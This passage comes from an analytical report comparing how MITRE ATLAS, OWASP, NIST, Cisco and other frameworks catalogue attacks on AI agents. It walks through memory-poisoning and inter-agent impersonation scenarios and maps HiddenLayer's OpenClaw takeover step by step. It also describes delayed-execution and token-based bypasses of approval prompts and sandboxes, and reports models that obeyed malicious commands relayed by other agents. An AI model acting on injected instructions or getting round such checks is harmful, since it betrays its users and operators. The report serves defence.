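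The second batch covered attacks in which the agent itself does the damage. MITRE dates these entries to 30 September 2025, but *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, places the release in October. Zenity counts seven techniques and seven subtechniques. MITRE lists one more new entry in the same release, for prompt injections that wait for a trigger. It gives totals of 66 techniques and 46 subtechniques.

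Several of the 14 techniques describe how an attacker learns what an agent can do. The attacker might ask the agent which tools it has, or look for its activation triggers, the events that start it working without a request. If the office assistant processes new mail automatically, an attacker who knows this doesn't have to wait for a salesperson to open the mailbox.

Other entries cover theft. In Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, an attacker reads the passwords and keys for an agent's tools from the configuration file where they are often kept. In Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, an attacker gets data out by putting it in the inputs of a tool that can write or send. This is the last step of the stranger's attack on the office assistant, which ATLAS had covered only loosely in 2024.

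The remaining entries concern lasting control. In Modify AI Agent Configuration, the attacker changes an agent's settings. The change persists across sessions and affects every agent that shares those settings. AI Agent Context Poisoning covers hostile instructions that stay in the text a model works from, either in one long conversation thread or in the agent's memory.

### How memory poisoning works

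Many agents save notes about a user's preferences and load them into later sessions. The user controls these notes through ordinary conversation, with requests such as "remember that I prefer short replies". A prompt injection can make the same request. Against the office assistant, the attack could run as follows:

1. A stranger sends an email that asks the assistant to remember that all quotations should also go to an outside address.
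2. A salesperson asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the model reads the email.
3. The model treats the sentence as a preference and saves it as a note.
4. The session ends. The salesperson may even delete the email, but the note remains.
5. A week later, the host loads the saved notes into the context of a new session, next to the salesperson's real preferences.
6. The salesperson asks the assistant to send a quotation, and the stranger gets a copy.

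An investigator who reads only the log of the last session will find no hostile text from outside, because it entered in an earlier session. By the last session, the note looks like something the salesperson wanted. In the thread version, according to MITRE, a single message in a shared Slack channel can influence how an agent treats everyone else there.

MITRE's July 2026 file includes a case study of memory poisoning against ChatGPT. Researchers hid instructions in an email or document, using white or microscopic text. The instructions, which ChatGPT saved as memories, were to retain sensitive information from conversations and carry out the attackers' actions in later ones. ChatGPT collected mailbox contents and email addresses through its connected services, then sent data out by opening web addresses that each encoded one character and its position. MITRE grades memory poisoning as Demonstrated,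 the middle of its three grades of evidence.

### Defences for agents, and a way around one of them

MITRE had created all 26 mitigations in the September release by March 2025, before ATLAS had agent techniques. On 29 October it added six mitigations for agents, two of which would have stopped the stranger's original email. The first, Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions, has a person approve an action before the agent takes it, with more scrutiny for more serious actions. The second, Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data, has the operator limit the agent's tools once outside material has entered its context.

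Three of the other mitigations concern permissions. For instance, an agent that acts for a salesperson should not have access that the salesperson lacks. The sixth, Memory Hardening, protects saved notes. In the current wording, from July 2026, MITRE recommends recording where each note came from, keeping earlier versions and rolling back suspicious changes. An operator who recorded sources could see that the note about quotations came from an email.

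Six days later, MITRE created an entry for a way around the restriction on tools. In Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, the attacker instructs the model to wait for the user's next request before acting. If the host restricts tools only during the turn when the model reads the email, the restriction has lapsed by the time the model acts. The operator could keep the restriction for as long as the email remains in the context, but memory poisoning would still get around it, because the note is loaded from memory into a new session that doesn't contain the email.

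In late October MITRE also added Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, which lists email, shared documents and service desks as routes for injections.

### The entries of early 2026

Zenity presents the next group of techniques as part of the first ATLAS update of 2026, though MITRE's file dates the entries to November and December 2025. In AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, the attacker uses an agent's tools to search places such as SharePoint, Slack or a code repository for passwords people left there. Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation covers an agent that deletes files for an attacker. In AI Agent Clickbait, the attacker designs a web page to trick a browser-operating agent into clicking a button or copying and running malicious code.

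AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning covers cases where a tool works correctly but retrieves hostile content, such as a planted document. It overlaps heavily with indirect prompt injection, but it is still useful to operators because it directs attention to the data that tools can reach, including internal data that staff would normally trust.

Another entry from this group, AI Service API, has less to do with attacks on agents. It is based on SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, so they looked like normal traffic to an AI service. The victim did not need to run an agent, so counting this entry as an "agent technique" overstates how much of ATLAS covers attacks on agents.

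MITRE created several more entries in the last days of January 2026. Escape to Host covers an attacker who breaks out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever the agent runs. One way is to change the agent's settings so that its commands run outside the sandbox. Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool covers an attacker who puts a hostile tool where people look for tools. MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* preserves the original wording, which cites as examples GitHub, npm and a hub for the OpenClaw agent. MITRE has since moved the entry into a broader one that also covers poisoned models and datasets.

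### When ATLAS began to cover MCP

Every ATLAS release since spring 2026 covers MCP. MITRE created AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) on 30 March 2026. It rewrote the entry in July, but MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* still showed the earlier text in August. That earlier version describes an attacker gaining lasting access by poisoning an agent's tools, whether built-in or available "via Model Context Protocol (MCP) connections". The attacker may alter a tool's description or parameters, hide code in the tool or redirect its output.

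The claim was not quite right even before March. MITRE's mitigation on tool permissions, last changed on 23 December 2025, lists MCP servers as a place to enforce them. A more accurate criticism in February 2026, and one that was fair for about two months, would have been that ATLAS had an entry for publishing a poisoned tool but no general technique for the influence such a tool has on an agent.

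The March wording had a flaw of its own. It described poisoning as the compromise of benign tools already in the agent's environment. The currency converter was hostile from the day the sales company connected it, so on a literal reading it fell outside the definition. In the July text, MITRE states that a tool may be poisoned when its maker first publishes it, and divides the technique into three:

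- Definition and Instructions covers hostile text in a tool's description, including shadowing.
- Implementation covers hidden code, such as the malicious line in postmark-mcp.
- Runtime Response covers a tool that deliberately returns hostile results.

MITRE had also created AI Supply Chain Rug Pull on 30 March, for components that turn malicious in an update. Together, these entries cover three attacks that had no adequate entry in mid-2025: poisoned descriptions, tools changed after approval, and interference between servers.

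All of them concern malicious tools. The consent flaw in FastMCP involved a legitimate server that handled logins badly, so an entry on tool poisoning does not describe it, even though both attacks use MCP. It would therefore be misleading to say either that ATLAS covers MCP or that it does not.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and message through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands on the computer, and users extend it with "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that they download from a public hub. In early 2026 researchers published several attacks on it. MITRE (2026) analysed four of them in the *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation*, released on 9 February, six days after the date of the most recent case.

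The earliest case, dated 25 January, required little skill. A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public internet. He could read the credentials of connected applications in the agent's configuration file, and he could type requests into the chat window for the agent to carry out with full administrative rights inside its container. Exposed administration pages are a decades-old problem, but these also gave access to an agent that would use its owner's accounts on request.

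In the 26 January case, a researcher published a skill with a malicious prompt hidden in one of its files. He used a script to inflate the download count and make the skill look popular, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. MITRE's fuller case study describes the skill running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked the user before executing a command. The researcher had registered a web address that looked much like the hub's, so the request seemed legitimate and the user agreed. The command only contacted the researcher's server and displayed a warning, but it could have stolen credentials or installed malware.

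In the 1 February case, the victim clicked a link, and a script on the page opened OpenClaw's control page with a connection address that pointed to the researcher's server. The control page sent its access token there without checking the address. With the token, the script could log in to the victim's OpenClaw, turn off the approval requests and the sandbox, and run commands on the computer. A careful user would have relied on those two protections, but both were settings that anyone with the token could change. The attack took milliseconds and involved no prompt injection.

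In the case of 3 February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer turned OpenClaw into a remote-controlled agent by means of a web page.

MITRE broke each attack into steps, matched the steps to ATLAS techniques and joined them in a graph. It then looked for techniques that several attacks shared, reasoning that blocking a shared step would disrupt more than one attack. The recurring techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and Modify AI Agent Configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls such techniques "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on".

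That description goes further than four cases can support. Researchers carried out all four, and they choose attacks that are new or make a striking demonstration. A criminal might have used only the exposed control pages. The shared steps are a sensible place to start defending OpenClaw, but they are weak evidence of what attackers do most often.

MITRE also reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", without marking which ones. The dates and numbers in its data file suggest five of them: Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, Escape to Host, two entries on exploiting software flaws (to steal credentials and to evade defences), and one on using a victim's agent to relay an attacker's commands. The other two are probably subtechniques, one for a user who opens a malicious link and one for a user whose agent runs a poisoned tool. "New to ATLAS" would have been more accurate than "unique",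 because MITRE's file links Escape to Host and both entries on software flaws to existing techniques in ATT&CK.

According to the report, OpenClaw's memory stored web pages, users' commands and the output of other people's skills in the same way, with no expiry date and no record of how much to trust each one. The same agent also read untrusted material and carried out powerful actions, and memory poisoning requires little beyond these conditions.

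### HiddenLayer's attack in ATLAS terms

The HiddenLayer case shows how an analyst uses the matrix. MITRE divides the case into 18 steps, eight of them preparation. The researchers studied OpenClaw's public code and configuration files and found the special markers that separate user messages, tool results and the model's private reasoning. They then wrote two sets of instructions, registered a web address and placed their material there. The other ten steps took place on the victim's side.

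| What happened | ATLAS technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The victim mistook the researchers' site for an official OpenClaw one | Masquerading | Defense Evasion |
| The victim asked OpenClaw to summarise the site, and it fetched the page | Drive-by Compromise | Initial Access |
| The model followed instructions in the page | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Execution |
| Forged markers made part of the page look like the model's own reasoning | LLM Jailbreak | Defense Evasion |
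| The agent downloaded and ran a script | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Execution |
| The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw loads into every session | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Persistence |
| The model received those instructions when the victim next used it | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | Execution |
| Every new conversation began with the hostile text, which took effect when the victim said hello | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread | Persistence |
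| The agent fetched a task list from the researchers' server and carried it out | AI Agent | Command and Control |
| The victim could no longer rely on the agent | Machine Compromise: Local AI Agent | Impact |

An analyst using the 2024 matrix could have labelled only four of these ten steps: the two injections, the jailbreak and the use of a tool, which ATLAS then called LLM Plugin Compromise. The analyst would have recorded an agent tricked into running a script, but the matrix had no suitable entries for the more serious part, in which the agent kept returning to the researchers' server for commands. MITRE added those entries between September 2025 and March 2026, so the current mapping is more complete than even the one MITRE could have made in February.

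The mapping also helps an operator decide where to intervene. Requiring a person's approval before the agent runs downloaded code after reading a web page would have stopped the attack at the fifth row. Preventing the agent from changing the file that supplies its standing instructions would have confined the damage to one session. The classifications are not always exact, however. MITRE labels the seventh row a direct injection, although the script, rather than the victim, entered the hostile text.

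OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that the project's community maintains, lists nine ATLAS entries, but none of the agent techniques. It classifies running an attacker's commands under Erode AI Model Integrity, which covers degrading a model's performance. The community also treats public internet exposure as out of scope for vulnerability reports, along with prompt injections that do not cross a security boundary. The first of MITRE's four cases was a public internet exposure.

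### Evidence and delay

The investigation was the first of MITRE's rapid response reports, which it intends for major AI security events. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) describes this and other changes to how MITRE maintains ATLAS. By then MITRE had also moved to monthly releases, made it easier for outsiders to submit entries, and added a website filter that sorts techniques by maturity, its grade for the evidence behind each one.

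Cunningham and Dotter credit one collaborative project, which began in 2024, with more than 45 new techniques and subtechniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. These totals cover more than agents. The project's 16 outside members included banks, Microsoft and several security companies. Its first scripts for re-enacting attacks dealt with prompt injection against company chatbots, so the practical testing material lagged somewhat behind the matrix.

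Requiring evidence makes the catalogue more useful. Each case study gives a tester a sequence of steps that worked on a real system, and the grades help an officer with limited time set priorities. MITRE grades the three kinds of tool poisoning differently: hidden code is Realized, hostile descriptions are Demonstrated and hostile responses are Feasible. An officer might reasonably check the code of installed servers first. Grades can also change as attacks do. Data destruction through an agent's tools was Demonstrated in the February report and Realized by July.

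In the OpenClaw report, MITRE uses maturity grades as a proxy for how likely an attack is in practice. This can mislead readers, because a single criminal with a single npm package is enough for the top grade, Realized. The grade shows that an attack has happened, but not how often.

The evidence requirement explains less of the delay in ATLAS entries than one might expect, though delay is the usual objection to it. Invariant Labs published the tool poisoning attack, with experiments on a widely used product, on 1 April 2025, and MITRE created its entry 363 days later. Sufficient evidence existed from the first day, because a research demonstration is enough for the lowest evidence grade, and MITRE now cites the Invariant Labs post in support of the middle one. By September 2025 the postmark-mcp theft had also provided a real incident.

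MITRE has been much faster in other cases. It created the entry based on SesameOp seven weeks after Microsoft's report of 3 November 2025, and published the OpenClaw investigation 15 days after the first of the four cases. The speed probably depends on who submits an attack and how much staff time MITRE can give it. If so, monthly releases and rapid reports are the right remedy, and MITRE would gain little by lowering its standard of evidence. That standard does have a drawback when nobody has yet tried an attack in public, because an operator may face the danger before a researcher demonstrates it.

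Relying on submissions also gives submitters influence over what ATLAS includes. Zenity has an obvious interest in that, because the techniques it contributed strengthen the case for the kind of product it sells. It tells security chiefs that traditional controls are no longer sufficient on their own, and that alignment with frameworks such as ATLAS is becoming a factor in purchasing.

This is not a reason to distrust the entries themselves, since anyone can check the definitions against the published attacks, and Zenity's catalogue is open to contributions from others. Bias is more likely in the choice of which techniques to add. Zenity's September batch concentrated on what an attacker can do with an agent inside a company, the setting its products protect. The batch did not include tool poisoning, which had been public for six months by then. That may be a coincidence, but a catalogue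 that depends on volunteers will tend to grow fastest in areas where contributors sell products.

### Techniques without defences

Naming an attack helps people recognise and report it, but MITRE has named some attacks without listing ways to stop them. In the February report, MITRE listed the defences against malicious links, Escape to Host and Modify AI Agent Configuration as "Still Under Investigation". In the July 2026 file, MITRE still links no mitigation to Escape to Host. For Modify AI Agent Configuration, it recommends red-team exercises, which can find the weakness but do not remove it.

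ATLAS had 37 mitigations by the end of July, but MITRE also links none of them to AI Agent Tool Poisoning or its three subtechniques. It does link mitigations to related entries. For the publication of poisoned tools, MITRE recommends that registries scan uploads. For data theft through an agent's tools, it recommends human approval and tighter permissions, among other measures. An officer who followed these links from one entry to the next could assemble a reasonable defence against the currency converter's malicious description.

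The same officer would do less well against postmark-mcp, which human approval would not have caught. ATLAS includes code signing, which lets a user check that nobody has altered a package since its publisher signed it, but MITRE links it to AI software and model files, not to agent tools. Signing would not have been enough anyway, because the thief was the publisher, though it might have helped a buyer notice that the publisher was not Postmark.

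MITRE maintains a separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND. It links attacks to defences through digital artifacts, which are the files, processes or network traffic that an attack touches and a defence can watch or protect. If an attack has no artifact listed, D3FEND cannot link it to a defence. In August 2026, D3FEND listed no artifacts for AI Agent Tool Poisoning, and MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* listed none either. The same was true of its pages on publishing poisoned tools, running them, collecting data through tools and destroying data through them, and each page included an invitation to contribute.

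A defence can exist even when a D3FEND page is empty. Invariant Labs had proposed pinning tool descriptions sixteen months earlier, and a stored fingerprint of a description is the kind of artifact D3FEND could list.

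## Studies that measured what the frameworks leave out, December 2025 to March 2026

Over the winter of 2025–26, several groups compared ATLAS and NIST's documents with lists of threats to AI systems. Most reported large gaps, but their results are inconsistent. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) rates the AI RMF's coverage of threats to MCP as "None". *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) credits the AI RMF with at least moderate guidance on 48.7% of threats to multi-agent systems. The two papers use different threat lists and define coverage differently.

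### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

In a multi-agent system, agents divide up work, assign each other tasks and often share a memory. Nguyen and colleagues examined how well existing frameworks cover the threats this arrangement adds to those of a single agent. They wrote an 86-chapter technical description of such systems and used a generative AI model to search it for threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the output. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories.

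Each of 16 frameworks was then scored on every item as 1 (minimal guidance), 2 (moderate, indirect coverage) or 3 (direct and specific mitigation). A framework's coverage is the share of the 193 items on which it scores 2 or 3.

The agent list from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, came first with 65.3%. ATLAS came fourth with 52.8%, or 102 items, and the AI RMF sixth with 48.7%, or 94 items. The best framework differed by category:

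| Category | Items | Highest-scoring framework | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | US Defense Department toolkit | 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | ATLAS, OWASP and the Defense Department toolkit | 2.14 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | US Defense Department toolkit | 1.68 |
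| Trust exploitation | 34 | ATLAS | 2.09 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 1.83 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | ATLAS | 2.06 |

Non-determinism, the tendency of a model to respond differently to the same input, had the lowest average score across the 16 frameworks at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340 and trust exploitation at 1.369. Five items scored 1 in every framework. Three of them concern planning algorithms that few office systems use, and a fourth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all category that no framework could be expected to address.

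Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category, but their table contradicts this. ATLAS averages above 2 in injection, trust exploitation and workflow architecture. An average above 2 requires more items to score 3 than 1, so fewer than half can score 1, and ATLAS therefore covers a majority of the items in each of these categories. The abstract's claim is probably a garbled version of another finding, that no category's average across the frameworks reaches 1.6.

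### What the percentages depend on

Nguyen and colleagues' 52.8% figure is for the spring 2025 release of ATLAS. That release had entries for poisoned document collections but none of the agent techniques and defences that MITRE added before the paper came out.

Nguyen and colleagues assessed the AI RMF together with AI 100-2, NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks, so the AI RMF's figure doesn't measure the framework alone. The direct, named coverage they describe comes from the taxonomy. They attribute most of the rest, 84 items with a score of 2, to the general duties under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. They separately scored a document they call "NIST GenAI", presumably the Generative AI Profile, and placed it in the lowest tier, below the AI RMF, even though the profile mentions prompt injection and the AI RMF does not.

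A score of 2 is also easy to get. ENISA's 2023 framework reached 50.8%, almost level with ATLAS, although Nguyen and colleagues write that it contains no guidance on prompt injection or on trust between agents. The US Government Accountability Office's 2021 accountability framework for auditors reached 40.9%. These documents call for access control, logging and supplier checks, which help against many attacks on agents, but an officer could follow them without learning that the attacks exist. If only direct coverage counts, OWASP falls from 65.3% to 14.5% and ATLAS from 52.8% to 9.8%.

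The choice of threats affects ATLAS's result as much as the scoring does. Data leakage and non-determinism make up 68 of the 193 items, and the published averages allow a rough estimate of how much they lower ATLAS's coverage. ATLAS averages 1.532 on the 109 items that Nguyen and colleagues assign to the operation of a system, for a total of 167 points. Trust exploitation accounts for 71 of those points and injection for 15, which leaves 81 points for the 68 items on leakage and non-determinism. Every item scores at least 1, so at most 13 of the 68 can have scored 2 or more. ATLAS must then cover at least 89 of the other 125 items, or 71%. Without those two categories, ATLAS's coverage would have been at least 18 percentage points higher.

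MITRE would have good reason to leave out some of those items. Non-determinism makes a system hard to test, but it is a property of models rather than something an attacker does. Several of the leakage items concern GPU memory or network traffic analysis, which conventional security frameworks may handle better.

Each item also counts once, regardless of size. One item on approval procedures contains three threats, while another in the workflow category contains at least 111. Some of these threats, such as monitoring dashboards that fail to record how blind users navigate them, are not attacks on agents by any ordinary definition.

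The way the list was compiled also biases it against NIST. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the AI model to explain why each threat differed from risks already documented for single models, so that the list would not repeat what the AI RMF and AI 100-2 covered. That made sense for finding new threats, but the list cannot be used to measure what share of agent threats NIST's documents cover, because it leaves out those they already cover.

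In describing their method and scoring, Nguyen and colleagues do not say how many people scored the frameworks or how often they agreed. Agreement matters a great deal here because scorers could easily interpret the middle score, "moderate, indirect coverage", differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety policies, uses a more careful scale. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 25% for limited information, and a promise that the company "may consider" something scores lower than a firm commitment. Many of the 2s in the comparison of agent frameworks would probably fall near the bottom of that scale.

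Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their items are plausible attacks derived from how systems work, not confirmed vulnerabilities. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a later review, retained only 22 studies that had tested a concrete attack on an agent, described it adequately and released material for others to reproduce it.

### Thirty-eight threats to MCP

Shen and colleagues worked on a narrower subject and asked for more evidence. They derived their list in four phases:

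1. They divided MCP into four surfaces (the user, the client, the messages and the server) and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each.
2. They compared each candidate with OWASP's lists for language models and for agents, with ATT&CK, and with earlier research on MCP. They mapped candidates that an existing framework fully described to that framework without giving them new identifiers, merged those with the same cause and split those that needed different defences.
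3. They kept only threats that somebody had carried out, in a laboratory or in real use. The evidence could be a vulnerability record, a security advisory, a researcher's demonstration or a poisoned tool in a public registry.
4. They sorted the remaining 38 threats into five groups by the kind of defence each requires.

The evidence in the third phase includes a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects clients to remote servers. A malicious server could supply a login address containing commands that the user's computer would run. The flaw resembles a conventional software vulnerability more than a prompt injection, and a list based only on attacks on models would probably have missed it.

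*MCP-38* is weak evidence about ATLAS, however, because Shen and colleagues rated a different MITRE framework, ATT&CK. They call its coverage "Indirect" and argue that an analyst would have to file a poisoned tool description under its technique for supply-chain compromise, although the mechanism is quite different. That was a fair criticism of ATT&CK in March 2026, before MITRE added AI-focused techniques to it in October, but it does not apply to ATLAS. Shen and colleagues may have confused the two frameworks, since at one point they write of "ATLAS credential access techniques" while citing ATT&CK.

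Anyone using the list in *MCP-38* to find gaps in ATLAS has to check each threat separately. ATLAS had covered memory poisoning since September 2025 and sandbox escape since January 2026. It had no suitable entry for tools that change after approval until 30 March 2026, later in the month *MCP-38* appeared. It still did not cover the confused deputy in an OAuth proxy, and it may never need to include threats of that kind.

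Shen and colleagues rated the AI RMF "None" because, they reason, it does not list threats and so cannot serve as a vocabulary for classifying them. They left it out of the second phase, where they compared candidates with frameworks one at a time. The rating therefore reflects the kind of document the AI RMF is, rather than the results of 38 separate checks.

In the second phase, Shen and colleagues gave new identifiers only to threats that existing frameworks covered partly or not at all, so all 38 threats on the list are gaps by construction. Still, some of their claims of novelty are too strong. They write that three threats, including the rug pull, have no OWASP analogue, but their own table places all three under OWASP headings. OWASP lacks an entry that separates a rug pull from other supply-chain attacks.

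### Missing attacks on models

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats: 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of harm involving AI) and 55 from research papers. They also examined 854 machine learning code repositories. The agents in the title are the researchers' own, part of a system built on GPT-4o that read more than 300 articles and extracted the attackers' methods, the vulnerabilities and the stage of development each attack targeted.

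The threats that the study reports as missing from ATLAS include theft of models through commercial LLM services, leaks of memorised training data, and jailbreaks that an attacker refines by asking the model to compare possible inputs. All three target a model and don't require it to have tools. The most frequent problems in the repositories were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, which security teams have dealt with for decades. The study supports the view that ATLAS is incomplete, but is little help to someone securing an office assistant.

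A language model reviewing the literature can also report false gaps, because a known technique may look new if the model describes it in unfamiliar words. Guarding against this would require someone who knows ATLAS well to compare each supposed addition with the existing entries.

### Cisco's framework and its verdict on ATLAS

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published its own catalogue in December 2025. In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) list 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content, with separate lists of threats to MCP and to supply chains. They wanted one scheme for both attacks and harmful output because attackers combine the two, for instance when a prompt injection gets past a content filter and also steals data.

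Cisco criticises ATLAS and OWASP for their limited coverage of agents, the AI lifecycle and harmful content. It also notes that NIST does not claim AI 100-2 is exhaustive, which is a mild objection because Cisco expects to keep updating its own list too.

Chang and colleagues summarise the comparison in a table of seven dimensions. For "Multi-agent/tools", they rate ATLAS "No" and AI 100-2 "Partial", and they rate their own framework "Yes" on all seven dimensions.

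Cisco's table uses a single "No" for both tools and multi-agent systems. For tools, this was wrong when Cisco published it, because ATLAS had included techniques for misusing an agent's tools and stealing data through them since September 2025, and matching defences since late October. The criticism is stronger for multi-agent systems, because ATLAS did not cover intercepting messages between agents or impersonating another agent in as much detail as Cisco's "Communication Compromise" objective.

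Nguyen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite verdict on an older version of ATLAS. They ranked it first for trust exploitation, partly because they read the techniques "Impersonation" and "Masquerading" as covering an agent that poses as another agent. That reading is generous, since MITRE's OpenClaw investigation used Masquerading for a website that a person mistook for an official one. Both groups could defend their ratings, but an officer who saw only one set of ratings would get a badly distorted idea of ATLAS.

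### The Cloud Security Alliance's missing columns

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association that also drafted an agent profile for the AI RMF, published a gap analysis in March 2026. The analysis focused mainly on the layer of a multi-agent system that assigns tasks, passes on authority and establishes each agent's identity. CSA proposed new techniques for attacks on that layer.

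By March 2026, ATLAS had a column for lateral movement and another for command and control (how an attacker directs compromised systems). CSA's further claim that ATLAS excludes both was therefore false by then.

The error probably came from an old copy of ATLAS. CSA counts 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 subtechniques, which are exactly MITRE's totals for version 5.0.0, released in September 2025. Even for that version, the claim was only half right. ATLAS had 14 tactics in 2024, and MITRE gave the next number to Command and Control, so that tactic was almost certainly the fifteenth. Lateral Movement became the sixteenth on 27 October. CSA also used version 16 of ATT&CK, which was older still, although MITRE had reached version 18.1.

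ATLAS has a column for *Lateral Movement*, but that does not settle CSA's broader concern. MITRE defines the column as techniques for gaining access to and control of further systems, and it calls AI agents "a valuable target" because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. This definition fits an intruder who takes over one agent after another. In some attacks on multi-agent systems, though, the attacker never takes over the agents that do the damage. Those agents act on a request from another agent because they trust it. For such attacks, ATLAS had an entry that was too general to act on, which is a smaller gap than the one CSA described.

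### Impersonation and delegated authority

Suppose the sales company replaces its assistant with four agents. A coordinator takes requests from staff and assigns tasks, a mail agent reads the mailbox, a records agent queries the customer database and a messaging agent sends messages. All four share a memory. The stranger's attack could now run as follows:

1. The stranger sends an email with a passage laid out like a task from the coordinator. It asks for the contact details of the largest customers and gives a "partner's" address for them.
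2. The mail agent summarises the email and copies the passage into the shared memory.
3. The records agent reads the passage, takes it for a real task and queries the database.
4. The records agent saves the result, with a request that the messaging agent send it to the partner.
5. The messaging agent sends the customer list to the stranger.

The forged task is an impersonation. The later steps misuse delegated authority, the permission the company gave each agent for other work. The records agent cannot send messages and the messaging agent cannot query the database, so an officer reviewing their permissions separately would find both suitably restricted. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which one agent makes a legitimate query, another sends a legitimate email, and auditing either one alone reveals nothing wrong.

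The two faults need different defences. If the coordinator signed its tasks cryptographically, the records agent could reject the forged one. But if the stranger's email misled the coordinator itself, the coordinator would sign a harmful task and the signature would be valid. To prevent that, each request would have to carry a record of who made it and what they wanted, and the messaging agent would have to refuse anything that went beyond that record. Shen and colleagues recommend labelling every entry in shared memory with the agent that wrote it, which would have shown the records agent that its "task" came from the mail agent. They also recommend keeping separate memories for agents that handle material of different trustworthiness.

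An analyst using the March 2026 version of ATLAS could classify the email as indirect prompt injection and the last steps as AI Agent Tool Invocation. Neither label indicates that one agent acted on the supposed authority of another, and the company would need to intervene at that step.

Some evidence suggests that models trust other agents too readily. *The Dark Side of LLMs*, an experiment cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found success rates of 41.2% for direct prompt injection, 52.9% for attacks through poisoned documents and 82.4% for requests from another agent. Some models refused a malicious command from a person but carried it out when an agent passed it on. The percentages match 7, 9 and 14 out of 17, so they are probably shares of the models tested rather than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Either way, a company cannot assume that a model that resists hostile users will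 also resist hostile agents.

### Failures that spread from agent to agent

Nguyen and colleagues describe a workflow of five agents. A planner and a researcher work in parallel and pass their results to an analyst, which sends its findings to a writer and a reviewer. The sales company might use this workflow to prepare quotations.

The researcher finds a supplier's price on a web page, but the decimal point is misplaced, so a £140 part appears to cost £14. The analyst adds the usual 25% margin and gets £17.50. The writer puts that figure in a quotation, and the reviewer checks the analyst's arithmetic, finds it correct and approves the quotation. The company has now offered the part for an eighth of what it pays. If an agent saves the price to shared memory, the next day's quotations will be wrong too.

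A mistake by the researcher reaches three other agents, while one by the analyst would reach two and one by the writer would reach none. An attacker who knew the order of work would therefore target the researcher, so a defender should put the strictest checks there. More reviewers at the end would help little if they all relied on the same price. A reviewer who checked the price against a second source, or a rule that blocked any quotation below the last recorded cost, would have caught the error.

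Whether this is a gap in ATLAS depends on how the wrong price got onto the page. If a competitor planted it, ATLAS has an entry for poisoning the data that an agent's tools retrieve. Nguyen and colleagues also credit ATLAS with documenting Morris II, an experimental worm whose prompt makes each assistant copy it to others. But a wrong price contains no instructions, and the agents spread it by doing their ordinary work. If the price was a typing error, there is no attacker and the failure is outside ATLAS's purpose.

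The AI RMF covers both versions because its definition of risk does not require an attacker. Under Map, the company should have identified what could go wrong in the workflow, and under Manage, it should have planned how to withdraw bad quotations. The company would not have learned from either function that its reviewer was checking the wrong thing.

### OWASP's ten risks and MAESTRO's seven layers

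Two other organisations had already produced schemes made specifically for agents. OWASP is best known for its ranked lists of weaknesses in web applications, and its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dated 2026, follows the same format:

1. Agent Goal Hijack: hidden instructions change what an agent is trying to do.
2. Tool Misuse: an agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully.
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse: an attacker exploits the access that an agent holds or inherits.
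4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a tool or other component from outside is malicious or compromised.
5. Unexpected Code Execution: text leads an agent to run an attacker's code.
6. Memory and Context Poisoning: false or hostile material affects an agent long after it enters.
7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: forged messages mislead other agents.
8. Cascading Failures: one agent's fault spreads to others.
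9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: people approve harmful actions because an agent presents them confidently.
10. Rogue Agents: agents pursue goals their owners did not intend.

The list covers the dangers in both worked examples, under the seventh and eighth headings. It also includes failures that involve no attacker, which ATLAS does not. A security officer could read it in an afternoon and use it to start a discussion with developers.

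OWASP's ten headings are too few to be very specific, however. When Shen and colleagues sorted their MCP threats under them, ten threats fell under supply chain vulnerabilities alone. That heading includes both the rug pull and DNS rebinding, which tricks a browser into contacting a private server, and a defence against one does not protect against the other. A scorer could reasonably count the heading as one threat covered or as ten.

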